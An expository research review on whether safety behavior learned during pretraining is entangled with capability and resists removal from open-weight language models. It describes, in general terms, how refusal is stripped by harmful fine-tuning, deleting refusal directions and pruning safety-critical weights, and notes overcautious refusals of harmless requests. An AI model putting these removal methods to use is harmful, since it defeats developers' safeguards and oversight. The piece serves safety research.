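# Does tying safe behavior to general capability make it harder to remove from a language model?

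## The claim and the conditions under which it holds

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to converse, write code and answer questions, and also to behave safely, most visibly by refusing to help with weapons, fraud or abuse. This safety training is easy to undo. Someone with a copy of a model can make it stop refusing by training it a little further on a small set of examples, and the model remains about as capable as before.

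Since 2023, several research groups have tried teaching models to behave well from the beginning of training, hoping that the behavior will last. It might last if it is entangled with the model's capabilities. A disposition (a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as refusing harmful requests) and a capability (something the model is able to do) are entangled if they depend on the same internal parts, so that removing one damages the other. If safe behavior were entangled with general competence, an attacker who removed it would also make the model less capable. This idea combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

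### Stages, weights and release

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a text to predict what comes next. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions, usually in three stages. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues built models with 6.9 billion weights each. Pretraining, the longest stage, used 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant, using about 4 billion tokens of sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. In the unmodified version of the model, the deliberate safety training took place in this last stage, roughly the final one percent of the text.

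As a text passes through the network, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that stands for something, such as the text being in French or the request being dangerous. Later layers use these patterns. Training produces whatever patterns help prediction, without anyone assigning them by hand. One pattern can serve many purposes, so safe behavior and general capability can depend on the same patterns.

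Post-training seems to leave most of this machinery alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports an argument that safety fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small dataset, acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) also worry in *Beyond Safe Data* that safety training at this stage may change behavior without much changing the underlying machinery. If so, an attacker only has to undo the suppression.

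How much that matters depends on who holds the weights. A company can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them so that anyone can download and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges safeguards much easier to remove from such open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figure is old, but it gives a rough sense of the cost.

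### Four steps

Laid out in full, the argument that entanglement makes safety durable runs as follows.

1. During pretraining, a model learns the safe disposition and its general competence through shared representations.
2. Because they share representations, removing the disposition disturbs the competence.
3. The disturbance is large under every method of removal the attacker could use.
4. Repairing the damage costs the attacker a lot.

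The conclusion depends on all four steps. If a reader gives each step a 70 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the whole argument has about a 24 percent chance. Each step could fail while the others hold, so each should be examined separately.

Step 1 fails if safety and competence depend on separate parts of the model. There is some evidence of such separation for harmful behavior. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes deleting selected weights to see which behaviors depended on them, and finds that producing harmful content relies on a compact set of weights distinct from those for benign capabilities. The ability to recognize and explain such content was also separable from the ability to produce it. Models that learned safety in pretraining may be organized differently.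 But *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) presents a way to pass safe behavior from a safety-pretrained model to an ordinary one, in which the first model corrects the second's answers token by token and the second keeps its general usefulness. If a developer can add safe behavior to a finished model, that behavior does not obviously need to develop alongside competence, although the copy may not have the same internal structure as the original.

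Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Suppose a model has a single internal pattern for "this text describes how to hurt someone", and uses it both to summarize crime reports and to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker could stop the refusals by breaking their connection to the pattern, and the model would still summarize crime reports as well as before. Removing the safe behavior damages capability only if both depend on whatever the attacker must change, and finding a shared pattern somewhere in the middle of the network does not establish that.

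Step 3 is a claim about every removal method, so it is much harder to support than to refute. If ten clumsy methods each wreck the model but an eleventh removes the safe behavior without much damage, the attacker will use the eleventh.

Step 4 can fail even when the damage is real and unavoidable, because the attacker may be able to repair it. If the model has lost some of its arithmetic, the attacker can retrain it on arithmetic, using correct answers from a copy of the undamaged original. How much training this takes depends on whether the ability was erased or is still in the model but no longer works properly with the rest of it. In the second case, the ability is likely to come back with little training.

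### A measurable definition

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, observe that the field has no standard way to evaluate resistance to tampering, so the claim needs a working definition before anyone can test it. Let M be the released model, C(M) its score on some measure of capability, and B the attacker's budget. The removal loss is then

L(B) is the smallest value of C(M) − C(M′) over all modified models M′ that the attacker can reach within B and that no longer refuse.

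Suppose a model scores 60 on a benchmark. A crude edit stops it from refusing requests but lowers its score to 35, a loss of 25 points. Careful fine-tuning costs a little more and lowers the score to 52, a loss of 8. Fine-tuning followed by a round of repair costs more still and lowers it to 58, a loss of 2. The loss an attacker faces depends on which method they can afford, so the average of the three isn't useful.

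Because the budget B covers repair as well as removal, the definition tests steps 3 and 4 together. The loss can only fall or stay level as B grows, since an attacker with a larger budget can still use any method that fits a smaller one. Any loss reported from an experiment is an upper bound, because the definition takes the minimum over all methods and an experiment tries only some of them. On this point, Hossain and colleagues cite an observation by Casper and others that papers proposing defenses often report withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside teams who attack the same class of defenses find that the best hold for several hundred.

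The nearest precedent is TamperBench, which approaches the same trade-off from the other side by capping the capability loss and looking for the greatest harm. For each of 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack, Hossain and colleagues searched 40 attack settings. They kept the one that made the model most compliant with harmful requests while its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without the cap, they explain, the search turns up models that look dangerous because they comply with everything, but that have lost too much ability to be of much practical help to a criminal. With the cap, at least one attack still raised each of the 21 models above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The removal loss for these models is therefore roughly a tenth of their score or less, for an attacker with the means to run such a search. However,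 these models come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the claim here concerns models that learned safety in pretraining.

The definition leaves two choices open, and either can change the answer. The first is how often a model must comply with harmful requests to count as one that "no longer refuses", since a model that complies with half of them may be much easier to produce than one that complies with nearly all. The second is how to measure capability. A general benchmark is the usual choice, and in TamperBench a fall of a tenth or more on MMLU-Pro went with a similar fall on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79 to 89 percent of cases. A model could still keep its general score but lose the one skill a particular attacker wanted, or the reverse.

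The budget also needs a unit. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, count the training steps needed to turn a model to harmful purposes without degrading its original performance. Steps are convenient but don't account for the attacker's skill. The paper proves that an attacker who understands a broad class of such defenses can restore fast training, though the model becomes somewhat larger, so the number of steps a naive attacker needs is a poor guide to how many an informed one needs. It also excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distill one (train a fresh model on another's outputs). Any sensible version of the claim has to exclude them too, because someone who can pretrain a comparable model does not need the released one.

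The claim has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, removal loss is large only at small budgets, so a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars ends up with a damaged model but a better-funded group does not. In the strong version, the loss stays large even at budgets approaching the cost of pretraining. A single run in Tice and colleagues' experiments took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-center chip, so the strong version would have to hold against an attacker who could spend thousands of such hours on that model. The weak version has some value if each attacker works alone. But when the weights are open, one competent person can pay for the removal and repair, then upload the result for others to use. The budget that matters is therefore that of the most capable person willing to publish.

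### Other reasons a behavior might last

Safe behavior can survive an attack or further training without being entangled with general capability, so its survival doesn't necessarily support the four steps. There are at least three other explanations.

One is ignorance. If developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining text, a model that has lost its refusals still cannot give much dangerous help. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, which tests this approach, starts from the fact that users can fine-tune refusal away and offers filtering as protection that does not depend on refusal. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a finding that filtering text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning biohazard capabilities through fine-tuning than post-training safeguards did. This is a strong result for filtering, but it is not evidence of entanglement, because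 the attacker has to overcome the model's lack of knowledge.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data also has limits. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which a model should say what a drug does but refuse to name a drug that causes a given harm. They trained small models on it from scratch. Models trained without any text that went from a harm to a drug could still work out the answer from the remaining texts, and attacks succeeded 43.2 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes brought attack success close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Dangerous and useful knowledge were tied together in this case, so the developer could not remove the dangerous knowledge without losing some of the useful knowledge.

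A second rival explanation is quantity. Pretraining is so much longer than post-training that the model may have had more practice at a behavior taught throughout it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared models that received feedback on their text throughout training with models that received it only for the last half or the last tenth. On a test of leaking personal data, where lower is better, the scores were 0.0013, 0.0018 and 0.0023, respectively. They concluded that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback, an explanation that doesn't require shared representations. Later evidence complicates this explanation. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI only at the very end of base training, using about a tenth of the data, the finished assistant chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the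 time, against 13.2 percent when the documents ran through the whole of training. Neither quantity nor an early start made much difference there, which also fits poorly with the view that behavior is more deeply embedded when it is learned early.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the later training did not push against the safe behavior. Training a model on school mathematics does not encourage it to help with fraud, so if it still refuses afterwards, that may show only that the exercises put no pressure on refusal. An attacker trains directly against refusal. However, even training that does not target a disposition can weaken it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that the effects of midtraining on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training.

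The four explanations differ in what they predict for a determined attacker who gets rid of the refusals.

| Why the behavior lasted | General capability after removal |
|---|---|
| Entanglement | Drops, and is expensive to win back |
| The model never learned the dangerous material | Holds, though the model still cannot supply that material |
| The behavior had far more training data | Holds, though removal may take more data or computing |
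| Later training did not push against it | Holds, and removal is quick once someone tries |

Only a test that removes the disposition and then measures capability can pick out the top row.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern version of the claim begins with Korbak and colleagues in 2023. Their models were small, at 124 million weights, and the behaviors were modest: avoiding offensive language, not leaking personal data, and writing tidily formatted code. Their best method labeled each stretch of the pretraining text as good or bad, then asked the finished model for good text. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and kept most of the models' ability, whereas filtering out the bad text reduced capability on two of the three tasks. Part of their case for starting during pretraining was that large models resist forgetting their training text, so it is better to prevent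 a bad habit than to train it away later.

That is an argument about order, and it asserts none of the four steps. The method is even hard to reconcile with step 2. A model trained this way learns to continue both kinds of text and uses a label to keep them apart, so good and bad conduct draw on the same competence by design. Korbak and colleagues found a good way to make a model switch between the two, but nothing in their result suggests that the model would be less competent when switched to bad conduct.

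Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the approach to models with 1.7 billion weights, using pretraining text that included refusals and moral explanation. They argue that alignment is not unlearning, because training a model to refuse leaves its harmful knowledge in place. They also propose the Outer Onion Hypothesis, that post-training removes risks near the surface of a model's behavior, but risks absorbed in early pretraining are much harder to remove.

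The hypothesis is about risks. Using it to argue for durable safety requires assuming that good behavior absorbed early is just as hard to remove. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the hypothesis, and the slogan gives a reason to doubt it. If post-training can cover harmful knowledge without unlearning it, an attacker's fine-tuning can presumably cover a safe disposition in the same way. The attacker only needs the model to comply, whatever dispositions remain underneath. Maini and colleagues do have evidence that a behavior persisted through a round of harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, but nobody was trying to remove that behavior. The evidence doesn't establish steps 2, 3 and 4, or most of step 1.

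In January 2026 Tice and colleagues studied how a model expects an AI to act, a broader question than whether it refuses requests. They used the term "alignment prior" for the range of aligned and misaligned behaviors that a model draws on, before any post-training, when asked to play a given character. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, about one percent of the training text, lowered the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option from 45 to 9 percent on their main set of questions. They expect tendencies acquired early to be hard to overwrite, and cite earlier work by Ji and colleagues in which models drifted back toward what they had learned in pretraining. The possible cause they point to is the sheer amount of pretraining, which is closer to the quantity explanation than to entanglement. They also found that average capability scores were 2 to 4 points lower in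 the models with the added documents. This drop is a safety tax, the capability lost when a developer instills the disposition, and does not measure what an attacker would lose by removing it.

Li and colleagues (June 2026) come closest to asserting step 1. They inserted short safety verdicts between passages of the pretraining text, so that learning to predict the text included learning to judge it. They describe the result as self-monitoring built into language modeling. They considered attackers who could send prompts and training data to a company's servers but had no access to the weights.

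Steps 2 and 3 appear in print, though for models that developers would deliberately build to break when fine-tuned. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, discusses proposals to release a model in a state where small fine-tuning attempts either miss their target or cause a broad collapse in capability. He rates the proposals' feasibility as moderate for now and would treat them as a deterrent, which amounts to the weak version of the claim. The hope is that pretraining might form a similar link without anyone having to engineer the collapse.

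## How pretraining could join a disposition to competence

The first step of the argument holds only if training builds safe behavior and competence out of the same parts. The most detailed attempt at this is SafeLM, a model that Maini and colleagues trained on text they had rewritten for the purpose.

### The SafeLM recipe

The researchers started with a large collection of educational web pages and graded them for risk from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded a sample using a rubric. Under the rubric, a page with mild swearing gets a 1, one with stereotypes or non-graphic sexual content gets a 3, and one with threats or instructions for illegal acts gets a 5. Two cheaper models graded the rest, and the researchers kept the higher of the two scores to miss as little harm as possible. Automatic grading can go badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, one candidate grader, gave a 4 to an article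 about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

The same Llama model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the information and explaining what was harmful about it. A program picked the style at random from a dozen, including a podcast, a textbook chapter and a talk between parent and child. The instructions required every sentence to be harmless when read alone. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

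The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, which ties refusal less closely to one character. They then rewrote the dialogues as articles that teach the moral point without the conversation.

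Finally, the researchers inserted a special warning token at 5 percent of positions in the harmful passages they had otherwise left unchanged, and never in safe text. The trained model can therefore estimate, at any point in a text, how likely the warning token is to come next. Safe Beam Search, a companion procedure for generating text, keeps several candidate continuations and uses this estimate at each step to discard the half most likely to lead to the token.

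### One document, a fact and an attitude

Maini and colleagues show one page before and after rewriting. The original is an archive entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes the positions of the three Black victims' bodies, says such postcards were popular souvenirs, and includes leftover website text about image counts and comments. Nothing in it condemns the killings. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was, connects it with racism, and calls it "a very painful part of our history".

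A model learns from this conversation as it does from any other text, by prediction. If p is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, then for a document of tokens x₁ to x_T, training tries to reduce

loss = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

To predict the word "lynchings" in the parent's answer, the model needs to know the name for what the child has described. To predict "painful" a few words later, it needs something like an attitude, or at least a sense of how a decent adult talks about such things. The training loss has a term for each word and doesn't distinguish facts from attitudes. Errors on both words lead to changes in the same layers. If the network already has a pattern that stands for a mob killing, using it for both predictions takes less capacity than learning a second one. Over 100 billion tokens, this kind of reuse could tie a great deal of knowledge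 to disapproval.

This argument for sharing is plausible, but the formula doesn't require sharing. The network could store the facts in one place and learn separately that parents, teachers and podcast hosts speak gently about terrible events. The attitude would then be tied to those speakers, and other speakers might not have it. Varying the styles discourages this separation, though not as much as it could, since most of the printed instructions call for someone addressing middle-school pupils. The marked passages encourage it, because there the model has to predict harmful text as its author wrote it, so it keeps being trained to write without the attitude.

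The rewriting can also lose facts. The printed opening of the conversation leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade, and the child mentions trees that weren't in the original. Text that teaches the attitude well but the facts badly isn't a good way to tie the two together.

Post-training starts with a network that has already learned what lynching was and can write about it in many voices. The safety examples used in post-training mostly pair a harmful request with a refusal. The network could fit these examples with a small change, by linking an existing internal pattern for danger to a few words of apology. Once its errors are small, further training has little effect. Maini and colleagues cite work by Qi and others, which found that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of a reply.

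Evidence from inside an ordinary model fits this account. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers publish copies saved during training. It compared the model's internal patterns by their cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. After 1,000 training steps, the pattern that distinguishes moral from neutral text had a cosine of 0.869 with its finished form, and by the end of pretraining this had risen to 0.999. The pattern turned by about 40 degrees during post-training and then stopped changing. The pattern that controls refusal had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest forerunner in the pretrained model. OLMo-3 seems to have acquired its moral understanding in pretraining and most of its refusal mechanism afterwards.

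The finding about moral understanding extends beyond OLMo-3. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from seven families before and after post-training and concluded that post-training selectively rewires a moral structure formed in pretraining. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) had argued that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, because even simple classifiers could use early-layer activations to identify harmful inputs with nearly perfect accuracy. So ordinary pretraining already teaches a model to tell harmful text from harmless text. The SafeLM recipe might add practice at refusing while the model's internal patterns are still forming.

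### What a linear probe can show

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, looked for internal effects of this recipe. They trained models of SafeLM's size on 600 billion tokens and added the altered data at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all. Each model saw only safe text until the altered data was added. They then applied a linear probe to each model.

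A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers without changing the model. They feed in texts labeled safe or harmful and record the list of numbers h that each text produces at some layer. They then choose a list of weights w and a constant b to make w·h + b positive for harmful texts and negative for safe ones. A common score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher value than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If a weighted sum can separate the texts, the model contains the distinction in a form that its later layers could easily use.

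Without the warning markers, models trained on the altered data earlier separated safe from harmful text slightly better. The effect was clearer with the markers, and models trained with them from the start separated the text best. The first and middle layers showed similar trends but less separation than the last layer.

The result with markers is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model scores each possible next token by taking a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers. If a model has learned to predict the marker in harmful text and nowhere else, the weights it uses to score the marker must therefore be very like a harm probe. The researchers' probe mostly confirms that the model learned to predict the marker. The result without markers avoids this problem, but it is small, and starting earlier also meant training on more altered data. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did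 not rise steadily with the amount of altered data. But separation did increase with an earlier start, so the amount of data could explain the probe result as well as timing does.

More generally, probes can show that information is available inside a model, but not that the model uses it. Sam and colleagues' own models may be an example, since the ones that separated harm most cleanly were not the safest under ordinary text generation. Probes also can't show whether the pattern they find supports arithmetic or reading comprehension as well, which is what step 1 is about.

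A model can form a cleaner internal concept of harm even when its training data is badly behaved. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights on clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. Probes for toxic language worked better on the model trained with the most 4chan text than on the one trained only on clean text. If both moral education and 4chan can improve a probe's score, the score is weak evidence of a model's disposition.

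This study also gives a reason to doubt the mechanism itself. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is the direction, scaled to length 1, that represents a concept inside the model. The value is high when a concept's direction nearly coincides with another's, so that editing one disturbs the other. This is narrower than entanglement between a disposition and a capability, but it is one way in which the broader kind could arise. In a tiny network that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, a feature with little training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell sharply as its data increased.

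The billion-weight models behaved similarly under steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. Lowering the clean model's toxicity score from 41 to 20 raised its error at predicting ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88. A model whose training data was 10 percent 4chan started out more toxic, at 50, but weaker steering lowered its score to 16 and raised its error only from 2.62 to 2.65. Lowering this model's score to 3 raised its error to 3.23.

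If this finding carries over, the SafeLM recipe might reduce entanglement instead of increasing it. Training on a hundred billion tokens about harm and its context would give harm its own direction, which anyone could then edit with little damage to the rest of the model. It is uncertain whether the finding carries over, because the researchers studied toxic language, not refusal, and measured E_i directly only in the tiny network. Still, it gives some reason to doubt the assumption that more exposure in pretraining means more entanglement.

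### Recognizing harm and acting on it

The main objection to step 1 doesn't depend on the results of these measurements. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then decline because of it. Recognizing harm is a generally useful skill, which a model needs to moderate a forum, teach the history of Duluth or explain a phishing email to its recipient. Declining helps with none of these tasks. Pretraining is therefore likely to build recognition into general competence but much less likely to build in declining, which is the part an attacker wants to remove.

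Even models that nobody has attacked often recognize a harm and go along with it anyway. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models correctly identified a harm but still gave guidance that furthered it. The rate was 4 percent for human trafficking and 79 percent for surveillance, so the link between recognizing a harm and declining to help is evidently much stronger for some subjects than for others. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. When shown the pages of a harmful task and asked for a judgment, models reasoning step by step said to stop in 90 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 9 to 15 percent for harmless versions of the same tasks. Asking them for that judgment just before the final click reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points.

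These behavioral observations could have several explanations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction inside the model for harmfulness and another for refusal. They then gave the model harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm. The model normally answered no, but it switched to yes when the researchers shifted its internal activations along the harmfulness direction. Shifting them along the refusal direction, which normally makes a model decline, generally left the answer at no. Zhao and colleagues also report that a model's internal judgment of harm survives fine-tuning that trains it to comply. *HARC*, a defense published in July 2026, is meant to couple the two directions, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training had already done so. However, *HARC* is designed for attacks through prompts and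 doesn't cover fine-tuning or weight editing.

The most direct evidence comes from *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), a study of models that write code. Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on harmful examples. Before and after fine-tuning, they trained probes at every layer to separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 harmless ones. The probes scored nearly the same both times, and in the late layers the AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models. The fine-tuned models still had the information needed to refuse, but they almost never refused. Attack success rates on a standard set of harmful cybersecurity requests were 98.48, 96.97 and 97.47 percent.

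The researchers trained a new probe for each version of each model, so they caution that their results show only that harm remained decodable, not that the original safety mechanism was intact. Other measurements suggest that it was not. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning rotated the direction that represents harm by an average of 54.4 degrees. The probability that a model would begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

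If recognition were deeply tied to competence, such a large rearrangement should have greatly reduced competence. But the five models' average score on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, fell only from 41.95 to 38.17 percent, and one model, DeepSeek-Coder, improved. The fine-tuned models did, however, refuse 59 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, up from about 4 percent before the attack. They could still refuse, but their refusals no longer tracked harm, and an attacker who wanted a generally useful assistant would have had to fix that.

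The parts of a refusal can fail separately. Tian and colleagues looked at one fine-tuned model's replies to requests where the probability of an opening refusal was still above 0.9. In 22 of 32 cases, the model went on to produce the harmful content.

### Teaching the disposition in many contexts

This objection may not apply to a disposition learned in pretraining. The models in Tian and colleagues' study learned to refuse in the usual way, late in training and mostly from examples of refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary chat models refuse much less when the formatting tokens after a user's message are deleted, so their refusal seems to depend on that one place in the conversation. Podcast scripts and textbook chapters have no such place, and a model that has read disapproval of harm in a dozen kinds of writing, from many speakers, might have no single link between recognizing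 a harmful request and declining it that an attacker could cut.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining changed SafeLM's behavior as well as its ability to recognize harmful text. Before any post-training, it produced harmful completions for 11 percent of test prompts, compared with 44 percent for a model trained on the raw web text. This shows that a model can learn restraint during pretraining, but it does not show that this restraint depends on the same parts of the model as competence.

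Maini and colleagues also compared models trained with the warning marker throughout pretraining with models trained with it only in fine-tuning. After a round of harmless training on mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time on the first kind and about 30 percent on the second. This is better evidence that early recognition lasts than that early refusal does, so it supports the reply less than it may appear to. The marker is a recognition signal, which Safe Beam Search, a procedure outside the weights, turns into safe behavior. Someone who has downloaded the model can generate text without that procedure.

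After pretraining, SafeLM went through conventional safety training that included examples of refusal, which may have also given it the usual narrow link. An attacker who cut that link would then face only whatever resistance came from pretraining.

Sam and colleagues offer a hypothesis similar to the reply. Safety data may "integrate more deeply" into a model's existing structures and so be harder to remove later. They propose this to explain why a delayed start sometimes worked better, and they leave testing it to future work. Their hypothesis also differs from the usual argument because it holds that safety is harder to remove when general competence comes first, rather than when the two develop together.

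Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether refusal would be harder to remove if it drew on more of what a model knows about right and wrong. In OLMo-3, refusal draws on little beyond the perception of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, it appears to draw on moral content more broadly, though the evidence is a consistency check and not a full causal test. Tian and colleagues also attacked Llama-3.1-8B with harmful fine-tuning, after which it complied with 97 percent of harmful requests, about the same as the other models they attacked. If its refusal did have a broader moral basis, that gave no visible protection. But this is only one model, and it learned to refuse in the ordinary way, so the comparison counts against the reply without refuting it.

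A better test would repeat Tian and colleagues' experiment on SafeLM and on an otherwise identical model trained on raw web text. If the reply is right, harmful fine-tuning should not be able to raise SafeLM's compliance to the other model's level without also degrading its recognition of harm or some other ability. If SafeLM instead complied just as readily, while harm stayed decodable and its other scores did not drop, teaching the disposition in many contexts would not have joined it to competence.

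## Whether safety has its own place inside a model

Some researchers who have looked inside models for the source of safe behavior report a small component that controls refusal and does little else, while others report that no such component exists. These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different things. Most of them also don't measure how much capability an attacker would lose by removing safe behavior. A short calculation helps to separate that question from whether safety has its own component.

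### A worked example

The list of numbers that a layer produces can be treated as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose that an arrow s, of length 1, represents a skill such as arithmetic, and another arrow r, also of length 1, represents refusal. Let c be the cosine between them. Deleting the refusal direction means subtracting from every arrow whatever part of it lies along r, so the skill becomes

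s′ = s − c r,

and its squared length falls from 1 to 1 − c². The deletion has removed a fraction c² of the skill's squared length, which is 1 percent when c is 0.1, 25 percent when c is 0.5 and 49 percent when c is 0.7.

Unrelated directions in a large model are nearly at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest Llama 2 model, the squared cosine c² between two random directions averages 1/4,096, or about 0.02 percent. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) measured larger overlaps between refusal and two skills in a model with 2 billion weights. The cosines were about −0.22 for logic and +0.18 for coding, which would put the losses at about 5 and 3 percent. However, the model's refusals did not depend on the shared part.

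These percentages don't predict test scores. Real skills occupy many directions. If arithmetic used 50 equally important directions at right angles to one another, deleting any single direction could remove at most 2 percent of their total squared length.

The network may also be able to recover the skill from what remains. Suppose a later layer detects arithmetic by measuring how far an arrow extends along s. When c is 0.7, the deletion leaves 51 percent of the old signal, so making the layer about twice as sensitive would restore the full signal. In this example, the skill is permanently lost only if c is exactly 1 or −1. Some adjustment may happen without retraining. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites studies in which later layers partly compensated for a deleted component.

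The calculation can also understate the damage. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that deleting one of two directions at right angles can still affect the other, because the layers in between are nonlinear. A cosine of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing is lost, and only tests of the edited model can show the removal loss.

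### Evidence for a separate place

The best-known evidence that safety has its own place inside a model comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction in the activations (the numbers a model produces as it reads) that controlled refusal. Deleting it largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, with little effect on most capability benchmarks. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous and that nobody should try it without guidance.

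Deleting the direction worked less well on Llama 2 when the model received its developer's default instructions. The edited 70-billion-weight version then complied with 4.4 percent of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 62.9 percent without the instructions. An attacker can leave the instructions out, but the gap suggests this model could still refuse in some other way. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find such a direction. They also leave open what the direction represents, which could be refusal, harm or danger.

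Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights critical to safety in Llama 2's 7- and 13-billion-weight chat models. They scored each weight's importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to following ordinary instructions. The weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary instructions made up about 3 percent of the model. They also broke each block of weights into simple components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5 percent of these were critical only to safety. Removing either set raised attack success from 0 to over 90 percent, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 originally.

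The 3 percent figure depends on first setting aside the weights that safety shares with general ability, though it is often taken to show that the two are separate. When the researchers skipped that step and removed the weights most important to refusal, accuracy in the 7-billion-weight model fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing just the most important rank out of 4,096 lowered it to 0.38. Guessing would score about 0.37, since the six tests offer two to four answers per question, so both altered models had lost nearly all the ability the tests measure. The study therefore found a large overlap between safety and general ability, along with a small remainder that served safety alone, and an attacker needs to remove only that remainder.

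Wollschläger and colleagues later found that more than one direction controls refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. These directions form cones of up to five dimensions, in which any positive mixture of directions also controls refusal. They also found that a better-chosen direction did less incidental damage. The drop in score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, was 40 percent smaller on average. Some of the apparent overlap between refusal and competence must therefore come from how researchers estimate the refusal direction.

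Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot perform. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, so deleting one would remove 16 to 36 percent of another's squared length. But pushing a model along any of the 11 directions increased refusals in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. Deleting the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

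Refusal therefore has more internal structure than a single direction, but that doesn't make it harder to remove. Young points out that even with several refusal directions, an attacker may need to delete only one. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change the layer and the position in the text where the refusal direction appears.

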